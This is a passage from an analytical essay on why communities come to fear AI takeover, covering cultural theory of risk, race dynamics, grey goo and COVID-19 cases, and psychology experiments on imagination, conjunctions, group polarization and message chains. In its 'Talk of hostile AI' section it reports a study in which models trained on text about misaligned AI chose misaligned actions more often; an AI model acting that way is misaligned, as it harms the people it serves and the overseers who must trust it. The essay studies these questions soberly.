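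*A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1998) found a similar result among 129 residents of Norwich, England. The qualities people saw in a hazard explained far more of their concern about it than their cultural outlook did. The comparison somewhat favours the qualities, because questions about a hazard should predict worry about it better than questions about society do.

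The measurements may be partly to blame. Brenot and colleagues say they tested a particular questionnaire, not the theory itself, and that questionnaire had faults. Answers meant to measure the same outlook often didn't correlate, and people who scored high on hierarchy tended to score high on individualism as well. Kahan points out that with separate scales the same person can count as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, in which case the theory doesn't predict what they will fear.

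Kahan's successor theory, cultural cognition, replaces the separate scales with two continuous ones, from hierarchy to egalitarianism and from individualism to communitarianism, so everyone has a single position on a map. In American samples, answers on each scale are much more consistent with one another. Kahan also attributes beliefs about danger to ordinary psychological processes, which he thinks work differently in people with different values. Douglas and Wildavsky had held that people believe in certain dangers because those beliefs support their way of life, which leaves it unclear how people acquire the beliefs.

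This is a better theory, but the evidence for it isn't decisive. Kahan suspects that his survey questions would work badly outside the United States. *Comparing cultural theory and cultural cognition theory survey measures to each other* (Johnson and Swedlow, 2020) found that neither theory's measures were consistently better at predicting the direction of people's judgements.

A weak tendency in individuals can produce a mild lean in a community that people choose to join. Suppose an outlook has a correlation of 0.2 with worry about some danger, and a group attracts people who are two standard deviations above average on that outlook, roughly the top 2% of the population. If the relationship is linear, their average worry will be 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations above the population's, so the typical member will be more worried than about two thirds of the public. That might get the group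 talking about the danger, but some other process would have to turn this lean into a preoccupation.

There is slight evidence that attitudes toward AI follow the pattern Douglas and Wildavsky described. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found more optimism about AI among men and better-off people. They suggest that people see AI as part of a system that works for some and not for others. But income and sex aren't worldviews, and nobody has shown that cultural outlook explains why the AI safety community in particular worries about takeover.

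It is easy to invent an explanation, though. One could say that people who prize intelligence naturally fear something more intelligent than they are. If the same people had ignored the danger, one could say that they naturally can't believe intelligence would do them harm. Since this kind of reasoning fits both outcomes, it doesn't explain either. Cultural theory can avoid this problem only if someone measures the members' values first and then predicts which dangers they will take seriously.

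### Expectations that change the outcome

A future scenario can also catch on because it gives people something to do. Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology attract money, staff and allies before the technology exists. *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (Van Lente and Rip, 1998) traces how a label helped turn scattered work on membranes into a recognised field. Once people spoke of "membrane technology" as something with a future, funders could support it and researchers could present their work as part of it.

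Warnings can do this as well as promises. If misaligned AI will destroy humanity unless somebody solves a technical problem, technical people have a job to do. This account predicts that a community will prefer scenarios that give its members work to do and funders something to fund, as AI safety now does. A danger that nobody can do anything about should attract fewer people, even if it is just as likely.

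Expectations may also come true because people act on them. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts, as when a flood warning persuades a town to build a wall that keeps the water out.

A rumour can do harm without being self-fulfilling. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues discuss the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. The claim led some parents to refuse the vaccine, which raises the risk of measles, but it didn't make the vaccine cause autism. With AI, the claim that talk of a race starts one needs to be checked separately from the claim that talk of hostile AI makes AI hostile.

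#### Talk of a race

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) argues that the language of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend a year on safety testing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the company making the choice.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 10 | 0 |
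| Company skips testing | 8 | 4 |

Both companies do best if both test. But a company that tests while its rival skips gets nothing, so its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. If it thinks the rival will skip with probability q, testing is worth 10(1 − q) and skipping is worth 8(1 − q) + 4q. Testing is better as long as q is below one third. If enough articles about the race push both companies' estimates above one third, both will skip, and each will see the other do what the articles predicted.

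If the 8 were a 12, a company would gain more by beating a careful rival than by being careful alongside it. Skipping would then be better whatever the rival did, and the companies would race even if nobody talked about racing. So whether race talk causes races depends on which of these situations the companies are in. Their public statements are poor evidence of that, because a company that wants to race has good reason to say that its rivals left it no choice.

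People have raced against rivals who weren't really competing. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The American project continued, and the next year the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

In AI, the best evidence is what founders have said. In 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with others that year. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and critically influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

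This is decent evidence that warnings affected who built advanced AI, and perhaps when. But it comes from one founder, who had reasons to like the story. It also doesn't show that there would have been no race without the warnings, since AI systems were improving anyway and companies could see there was money in them. Nobody has a good estimate of how many years the warnings sped up or delayed advanced AI, or of how much safety work they inspired at the same companies.

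#### Talk of hostile AI

Language models learn from text people have written, including many stories in which AI systems turn on their makers. A model might learn from those stories how an AI is supposed to behave. Researchers can test this claim directly, unlike the one about races, by training similar models on different text.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving badly or well. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

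The mechanism works in small models, at least when they answer questions about what they would do. Its effect is much less certain in the largest systems, which go through far more training after this stage. The experiment also doesn't give people a strong reason to stop discussing AI takeover. A company could leave that discussion out of its training text, or add more examples of AI behaving well, and readers could still have the warnings.

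### Two warnings with opposite endings

Two well-known warnings, one about runaway nanomachines and one about COVID-19, provide concrete cases for trying out these accounts. The nanomachines never appeared, but the pandemic did. The contrast is useful, but because the cases were chosen for their different outcomes, they can't show how often such communities are right. One hit and one miss could come from a community that is right nine times out of ten or from one that is right once in ten. Telling which would require a list of every alarm the community raised, including the forgotten ones, and every disaster it failed to mention.

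The people involved had also largely changed in the decades between the two warnings, although the rationalist community (the people around LessWrong) grew partly out of futurist circles that included many of those who had discussed nanomachines in the 1980s and 1990s.

#### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He imagined one that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion. Drexler noted that they would outweigh the Earth within two days, unless they ran out of raw materials first. Machines that could live on plants and animals might reduce the biosphere to dust, a scenario that became known as grey goo.

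In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that people should give up some research on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because self-replicating technologies were too dangerous. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a murderous swarm of nanomachines, followed in 2002. In 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the phrase.

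Nobody had built a self-replicating nanomachine in all that time, or come close. The amplification framework explains this part well. People paid more attention because the story had a memorable name and a terrifying image, and because Joy, a prestigious messenger, took it up. None of these made the danger any more likely. Joy did offer arguments, so some readers may have learned something, but no accident or experiment had prompted the alarm.

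Drexler, the scenario's author, later turned away from it. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular machines could make things without free-roaming replicators. A fixed factory would be simpler and more efficient, and it couldn't escape and eat plants. Someone could still build a runaway replicator on purpose, but it would be difficult to engineer and wouldn't happen by accident. They thought weapons and arms races deserved more concern. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The same year, a report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering moved self-replicating machines to an appendix and concentrated on whether tiny manufactured particles might be toxic.

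Drexler and Phoenix gave reasons for the retreat, so it wasn't just a change of fashion. But other people had wanted the subject dropped. By 2003, the US government had committed billions of dollars to nanotechnology, mostly for new materials and other work unrelated to replicators. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley, who argued that Drexler's machines were impossible, also complained that such talk was frightening children. This fits the sociology of expectations, since the vision that had helped make nanotechnology exciting had become a threat to its support. The fear also wasn't self-fulfilling, because having a scary name for a machine didn't help anyone build it.

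Cultural theory does less well. It can explain why the environmental campaigners of the ETC Group, who distrusted large companies, called for a moratorium on some nanotechnology in 2003. But a wealthy technology founder looks like the sort of individualist who should have dismissed the danger, and Joy did more than almost anyone to publicise it. (Nobody gave him the questionnaire, so a defender of the theory could say he was an egalitarian all along.)

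#### COVID-19 in early 2020

On 23 January 2020, China closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. A week later, the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan asked on Twitter whether this was the pandemic that public health experts had been warning about for years. On 13 February, Recode reported that the technology industry was terrified of the virus and that some people had stopped shaking hands. Many outsiders thought this was silly. At the start of the month, a *Washington Post* headline had called flu a much bigger threat for now. At the end of February, Jacob Falkovich's essay "Seeing the Smoke", which LessWrong readers still remember, urged people to prepare even if their friends would think them strange. The World Health Organization first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March.

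The amplification framework helps explain why groups reacted so differently to the same news. For people who saw the virus as a kind of flu, it belonged to a familiar, well-understood system, as the train crash did. Others saw a government shut down a huge city and concluded that something new had appeared. The framework doesn't establish which reading was correct, and in February many people would have called the technologists' response the amplified one.

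At first glance, cultural theory again makes the wrong prediction, that Silicon Valley investors with a low opinion of government would be slow to believe in a danger that could justify closing businesses and confining people to their homes. Financial and career incentives don't explain much either, because in January very few of the people warning about the danger stood to gain from it.

A simpler explanation is that some of them were good at arithmetic. If an outbreak has 1,000 cases and doubles every five days, it will have 64,000 in a month. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate this kind of growth, even when they are educated and know about the problem. Those who had spent years thinking about exponential curves may have found it easier to take a small number of cases seriously. Their community had also been discussing pandemics for a long time, so they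 already had a context for the news when it came.

But retrospectives make the community's record look better than it was. Experts were also warning people. In mid-February, the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said that 40% to 70% of the world's adults might become infected. On 25 February, a few days before Falkovich's essay came out, an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told reporters to expect the virus to spread in the United States. People in technology circles disagreed with one another too. On 6 March, Elon Musk wrote that the coronavirus panic was dumb. The retrospectives are skewed because people who got it right have written about it since, and people who told their friends not to worry mostly haven't.

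Even good forecasters underestimated COVID-19. In *A Failure, but Not of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander noted that on 20 February superforecasters gave only a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the count did pass 200,000. He argued that the larger mistake was waiting for certainty. Someone who gave a serious pandemic a 10% chance in February had good reason to buy extra food, even though they would have looked foolish nine times out of ten.

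Following repeated doubling to an alarming conclusion helped people judge the risk of COVID-19, but the same habit had earlier helped to mislead them about grey goo. There were already thousands of COVID-19 patients, so epidemiologists could measure how fast the virus was spreading. The arithmetic for grey goo was just as correct, but it relied on a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, which Drexler had made up for a machine that didn't exist.

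## Experiments on imagining and describing a future event

Grey goo was easy to picture, which may partly explain why people took it seriously. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether picturing an event makes it seem more likely, usually by having students imagine an outcome and then estimate its chances. The students get no new facts in between that could explain a rise in their estimates.

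### Imagining one outcome

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Students who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better season record. Asking some students to also explain the outcome they had imagined made no further difference. Carroll took these results to mean that an event seems more likely simply because it has become easier to imagine.

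Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect on people's expectations for their own lives. Participants who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, came to think that event was more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, about 47% of homeowners who imagined enjoying the benefits of cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about the benefits. This experiment has the advantage of measuring what people did, but imagining the benefits could make someone want cable without changing any belief about the future.

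If events seem likelier when they are easy to imagine, then trying and failing to picture an event should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, using an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were likelier to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Trying to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms had the opposite effect.

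This may be why takeover feels remote to engineers who can't picture it, but difficulty picturing an event is only weak evidence that it won't happen. In 1930, most people would have struggled to picture one bomb destroying a city, which happened in 1945.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews these experiments and proposes a different mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well the evidence fits it, neglecting the evidence for other outcomes. On this account, any task that requires people to treat a possibility as true will raise their confidence in it. A reading group that spent an evening discussing what governments should have done before a takeover in 2031 could leave more convinced that the takeover will happen, even if nobody argued that it would.

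Reading groups also return to the same scenario repeatedly. Szpunar and Schacter (2013) studied this kind of repetition in *Get Real*. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. For each combination, the students imagined a positive, negative or neutral scene set within the next five years. A day later, they imagined some of the scenes once and others four times, and rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5. Negative scenes averaged 2.27 when imagined once and 2.77 when imagined four times. Positive scenes averaged 2.47 and 2.81, and neutral scenes showed no reliable difference.

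After one imagining, the students found negative scenes less plausible than neutral ones. This was reasonable, since the 15 students the researchers asked expected only 18% of their daily experiences over the next five years to be negative. After four imaginings, the students found negative scenes as plausible as neutral ones, so repetition had in effect removed their doubt. But these were everyday scenes with familiar people, and half a point on a plausibility scale can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

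### Adding detail

Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing even as it makes the scenario less likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations that year. The average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few high answers) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

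This is an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. The reading group would commit this fallacy if it rated extinction from engineered pathogens as more likely than extinction from any cause.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The question about Poland may also have reminded those who read it of a way a break could happen that the others had overlooked. In that case, the 0.14% was too low and the 0.47% may have been reasonable. The experiment shows that at least one of the averages was wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

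That defence doesn't work when people see both statements together. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., chosen at random from a health survey of adult men, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second. When the researchers changed the second statement so that the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. Much of the error therefore depended on the connection between age and heart attacks, not just on the extra words.

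Adding a motive can have the same effect. In another problem, students ranked by likelihood what the police might conclude about a businessman under investigation. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the option said he had killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. The motive rules out every other reason for the killing, such as revenge, so adding it can only lower the probability.

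Wording greatly affects people's estimates. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what *percentage* of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second a higher figure. When they asked *how many of 100 men* fitted each description, only about a quarter of respondents did so. Counting makes it easier to see that everyone in the second group is also in the first.

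A takeover story has many steps. If it has five, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story is about 33% likely (0.8⁵). With ten such steps, it is about 11% likely. A reader who finds each step convincing and judges the whole story to be about 80% likely greatly overestimates its probability.

People also tend to underestimate the probability of an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. If there were ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A detailed scenario such as "AI 2027" could therefore lead a reader to overestimate the probability of that particular story and underestimate the probability of other things going wrong. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but warned against using them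 as the main way to judge how likely it is.

### Listing the ways something can happen

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people, including mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience, why a car might fail to start. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. When the tree named only the battery, the fuel system and the engine, the mechanics gave "something else" a probability of 22%. When it also named other causes, such as the starting and ignition systems, the probabilities of all causes outside the original three added up to 44%. The mechanics surely knew that ignition systems can fail, but they gave that possibility little weight until the tree listed it.

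Tversky and the same Koehler explained this result in 1994 with support theory, which holds that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, written *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting A into several named possibilities usually raises its total support, because the names remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make the others more salient.

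Tversky and Koehler asked 120 students about the causes of death of a randomly chosen American. Some judged "natural causes" as a single category, while others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. The researchers divided unnatural causes in the same way, into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Sum of estimates for its parts | Actual share |
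|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Listing the parts raised both estimates, bringing the one for natural causes closer to the truth and taking the one for unnatural causes further from it. Without the true figures in the last column, nobody could tell in which case listing the parts had made up for overlooked causes and in which it had inflated an estimate that was already too high. There is no true figure for AI takeover, so estimates of its probability can't be checked this way.

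But a group can check whether it has treated both outcomes alike. Suppose the members of the reading group assign a support of 2 to "AI takes over this century" and 18 to "it doesn't", so their estimate is 2/20, or 10%. They then spend a year naming routes to takeover, such as engineered pathogens, hijacked weapons and a gradual loss of economic control. Support for takeover doubles to 4, which raises their estimate to 4/22, or 18%. If they spent as long naming ways a takeover might not happen, and that support also doubled, to 36, their estimate would return to 4/40, or 10%.

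This doesn't mean that 10% was right. If the members had forgotten about pathogens, naming them corrected a mistake. A list does most to correct neglect when it names causes that people already know are real, as it did for the mechanics. It is more likely to inflate an estimate when it splits only one of the possible outcomes into parts, or when people add together entries that overlap.

Listing examples can also lower an estimate. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people could judge a category less probable when it was divided into atypical examples. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone with nanomachines, or by turning the planet into paperclips, may become less worried than someone who hears only that AI might kill everyone. Sherman and colleagues found a similar effect with obscure symptoms.

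Imagining can also correct neglect if people get relevant facts along with it. *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, from MCAB Lab, a psychology lab at Duke University, describes a 2021 experiment in which this combination improved people's perception of COVID-19 risks.

### Tests with AI material

In three experiments published in 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms that AI is already causing. The 10,800 participants, in the United States and Britain, read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People generally worried more about the present harms in any case.

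This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is much weaker evidence about communities, because reading a few headlines takes almost no time, while a reading group has a limited number of evenings. The complaint could therefore be right about what people work on even if it is wrong about what they worry about.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, led by Tabi Ward. Each person read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Half of the stories followed a single victim, and the others gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story and ended up slightly higher among people who had read about a single victim. Participants rated those stories as more vivid, which statistically accounted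 for the difference in concern. The caption of one chart reverses the vividness ratings, apparently by mistake. The most compelling story was about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one that didn't come from a real news report.

The experiment measured readers' concern about nerve agents but not how likely they thought an attack was, and concern can rise without any change in perceived likelihood. Every participant read a story, so some of the overall rise in concern may have come from asking people the same questions twice. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable, but the difference was small.

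### Explaining a different outcome

If explaining one outcome makes people too confident in it, explaining a different outcome might correct that overconfidence. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) tested this in three studies.

The clearest experiment involved 115 baseball enthusiasts. Early in the 1993 season, they read reports on the seven teams in one division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. The average estimate was 46% among those who made it right away and 69% among those who first explained how the Expos might win. Other participants explained an Expos win and then a win by a different team. Their average estimate for the Expos was only 45% if the other team was the Cardinals and 51% if it was the Cubs, but 64% if it was the Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to win.

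People who explained how the Cardinals or Cubs might win the division didn't rank that team higher, but they did move up the Phillies, who were already leading and went on to win. Explaining one plausible alternative seems to have prompted people to consider the others, while explaining an implausible one didn't, and may even have suggested that the Expos had no serious rivals.

In another of the studies, Hirt and Markman gave 307 students evidence about whether risk-takers make better firefighters, balanced so that it showed no relationship. Students who explained why risk-takers might do better estimated a correlation of 0.65, and those who explained why they might do worse estimated −0.17. Students who gave two different explanations estimated between 0.26 and 0.33, close to the 0.32 estimated by those who explained nothing.

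In the remaining study, 548 students predicted the winner of a high school football game. The remedy worked even when the second explanation was for a bigger or smaller win by the *same* team. If that result holds generally, a group that argues over whether takeover will be fast or slow might become less sure that it will happen at all. This would need testing with people who care about the answer.

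The remedy brought people's estimates back in line with those of people who had explained nothing, but those estimates may not have been good either. The baseball fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance and ranked the Phillies at least as high. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly strong.

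For a group worried about takeover, the difficult part is probably choosing which alternative future to explain. If a sceptic asks the members to explain how AI proves to be a passing fad, they may find that as implausible as a Marlins win and leave more confident. They would do better to explain a future in which companies, after some expensive accidents, keep control of their systems through ordinary testing. Sceptics would similarly need to explain the version of takeover they find least absurd.

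Considering alternatives early may also help. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes a 1982 experiment by Craig Anderson in which some people explained both possible relationships between risk-taking and firefighting before seeing any data. This worked as well as adding a second explanation afterwards, which had left people with some preference for the explanation they gave first. A reading group could use this method by asking newcomers to write out two futures before their first meeting.

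Litchfield and Fan also found a drawback to writing several explanations in their own two experiments, which were about employees stealing from a burger chain. Doing so made people more willing to hold off and look for information, but it could also make them feel they needed no more data, because they already had several good explanations.

### Old experiments and long careers

Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown that explanations raise people's confidence in what they explain. But many of the experiments on imagining are small and date from before psychologists routinely published their plans in advance. If researchers mostly published successes, the published results would look consistent even if the effect often failed to appear. The effect is already missing from some published results, such as Carroll's on the season record.

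The evidence for the conjunction fallacy is stronger, since the fallacy appears in many different problems and among professionals as well as students, although its size depends heavily on the wording. There is weaker evidence that a single victim moves people more than statistics do. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated a well-known experiment on charitable donations with about 1,000 people and found no sign of this effect. The small difference between the AI stories might be real, but that experiment also needs to be repeated.

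The larger difficulty is that nearly all of these participants thought about an event for a few minutes, usually with no stake in it, while AI safety researchers may think about takeover for ten years. Experience didn't protect the forecasters in Istanbul or the car mechanics. It seems to have helped the baseball fans, because among those who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos lower estimates (a correlation of −0.41). But baseball fans see a champion every year, and nobody has had that kind of practice with AI takeover.

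Long study of a scenario could strengthen the effect or weaken it. Specialists imagine the scenario hundreds of times, and Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which the extra confidence from explaining a theory was still there a week later. But specialists also hear objections and work through other futures, which is roughly the remedy. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk covered about an hour, so it doesn't show which happens either. In an experiment that no one appears to have tried, a training programme could randomly assign half of its new researchers to spend their first three months on takeover scenarios and the other half to spend them on other futures, then ask everyone for an estimate at the end and again a year later.

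## Experiments on group discussion and retelling

Most participants in the experiments on imagining worked alone, but members of a reading group also hear what everyone else thinks. Psychologists have studied what difference this makes by having people discuss a question together, pass a message from one person to the next, or revise a guess after seeing other people's guesses.

### Discussion among people who agree

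In 1961, James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, asked people to advise imaginary characters choosing between a safe option and a riskier one with a bigger reward. In one problem, an engineer could keep a secure job on a modest salary or join a new company that might fail. After discussing the problems in groups, people recommended more risk than they had on their own. Later researchers found that initially cautious groups became more cautious.

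The effect extends beyond decisions about risk. In 1969, Moscovici and Zavalloni reported that French secondary school students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him together, and that students who disliked Americans disliked them more after discussion. They called this group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme view after discussion than before. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, count more than 200 studies that found it.

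*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado. Small groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with one another after the discussion, while the difference between the two cities' views grew.

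This was a small study, but it shows why a group shouldn't take its own growing certainty as a sign that it is right. After discussion, people in Boulder moved toward supporting a treaty on global warming, while people in Colorado Springs moved toward opposing one. Both groups became more certain, even though one of them must have moved away from the right answer.

Psychologists usually explain polarization in two ways. The persuasive arguments explanation is that people who lean the same way know different arguments for their side and learn one another's during the discussion. The social comparison explanation is that people like to be slightly further than average in the direction their group admires, so they shift their own views further when they find that the others are further along than they had assumed.

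It matters which is right, because learning new arguments can be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose four members of the reading group would each give takeover a 10% chance, but each knows one argument that doubles the odds, so they arrive at 18%. If their four arguments are different and independent, pooling them raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64%. Everyone is now far more worried than anyone was at the start, which can't happen when people just average their opinions, and nobody has made a mistake. If they all arrived with the same argument, they should stay at 18%.

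The 64% figure is right only if nobody held back arguments for the other side, but people mostly voice arguments that favour their existing view. Still, polarization that comes from hearing arguments is partly learning, whereas shifting one's view to keep up with others only amplifies what the group already believed.

There is evidence that both persuasive arguments and social comparison shift people's views. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which people shifted after seeing new arguments without knowing where anyone else stood, and others in which they shifted after seeing only where others stood. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates that tested the explanations against each other. Some groups contained subgroups with opposing views. Social comparison should have pushed these subgroups further apart, while persuasive arguments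 should have brought them together, since each side would hear points it had missed. The subgroups moved much closer together, though they converged least on popular topics, where people had probably heard most of the arguments before.

Some researchers concluded that arguments alone explain the shift. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determines of attitude polarization* defends that view against Sanders and Baron, who thought that people shift because they want to compare well with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. In 1986, Daniel Isenberg reviewed the experiments and concluded that both social comparison and arguments contribute, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which covers 11 experiments conducted mostly in West Germany, also finds somewhat more support for arguments. Some of these experiments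 asked people to estimate probabilities, which is closer to what the reading group does than rating a president is.

Social comparison may matter more for a question like AI takeover. Hale (1984), in *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, predicted that its influence would grow as questions became more ambiguous, and this one is very ambiguous. If Hale was right, more of the reading group's rise would come from members comparing themselves with one another than these experiments suggest.

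People may also persuade themselves by talking. Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four whose members leaned the same way on five political issues, such as national health care. The students met in pairs 15 times. At each meeting, each student had 30 seconds to give an opinion on an assigned issue while the other listened without replying. The schedule varied how often students spoke about an issue almost independently of how often they heard about it.

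Students ended up with more extreme views on the issues they had spoken about more often. Each extra statement a student made added about 0.09 points, on a scale where the most extreme view was 14 points from neutral. Six statements therefore added only about half a point, but they took just three minutes. Hearing from one more person added about 0.21 points, although that result was borderline. The total number of statements a student heard had no reliable effect.

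Speaking had the largest effect in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. A second experiment, in which some groups were told to reuse them and others to avoid it, confirmed this. If a member of the reading group explains the takeover scenario to newcomers every term and then hears them repeat her points, she might therefore become more convinced without learning anything.

Nearly all of these experiments lasted less than an afternoon, and groups can't keep polarizing at the same rate for long. If a group's odds doubled at every weekly meeting, an estimate of 10% would pass 99% within ten weeks. Some evidence suggests that established groups polarize less, perhaps because their members have already heard one another's arguments. So polarization better explains a rise during the reading group's first few months than one that continues for years.

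### Passing a warning along

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment on how information about a danger passes from person to person. The topic was triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety was disputed and which almost none of the participants had heard of. In each of 15 chains of up to ten people, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles that took different views, then discussed triclosan with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on.

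Most of the facts soon disappeared. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second person repeated 13 of them, and only three reached the end of the chain, all distorted. Later participants added seven more, two of which reached the end. The chains' messages also grew less alike, with one coming to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. On average, the share of information in one chain's message that was missing from another's rose from 53% at the first position to 87% at the tenth.

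Negative statements about triclosan survived retelling better than positive ones. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that the tenth person made about 24% as many negative statements as the first person, but only 11% as many positive ones. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to make the message more alarming, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

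The experiment doesn't show that people became more afraid as the message travelled, although their opinions tended to move towards the message they heard. Participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand, so the researchers had asked them about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead. The study therefore has no direct measure of their views on triclosan before they heard the message. The finding that people's judgements become more extreme comes from computer simulations.

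In one version of the simulation, everyone starts by rating the danger at 100 out of 100, and the first person hears a balanced message. She moves halfway towards it, to 75, but is still worried enough that she will probably pass on a slightly more alarming version. The next person hears that version and usually moderates her view a little less. After enough retellings, the message has no moderating effect, and the people who hear it still rate the danger at 100. Even when the simulated people and the original message are both neutral, chance changes to the message can push a chain to either extreme.

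Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether going back to the source helps correct messages passed from person to person. They had 154 people in 14 chains pass on written messages. Half the chains were about nuclear energy, and half were about food additives, which people dreaded less. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch read the original articles as well as the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other read only the message.

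Reading the articles made people more accurate, with a distortion rate of 20% compared with 61% in the other branch, although in the nuclear chains it didn't make their messages reliably less negative. People who read both the articles and the fifth person's message still wrote more negatively than the first people in the chains, who had read the same articles. Perhaps the message led them to notice the frightening parts of the articles. But with only seven people in each branch, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

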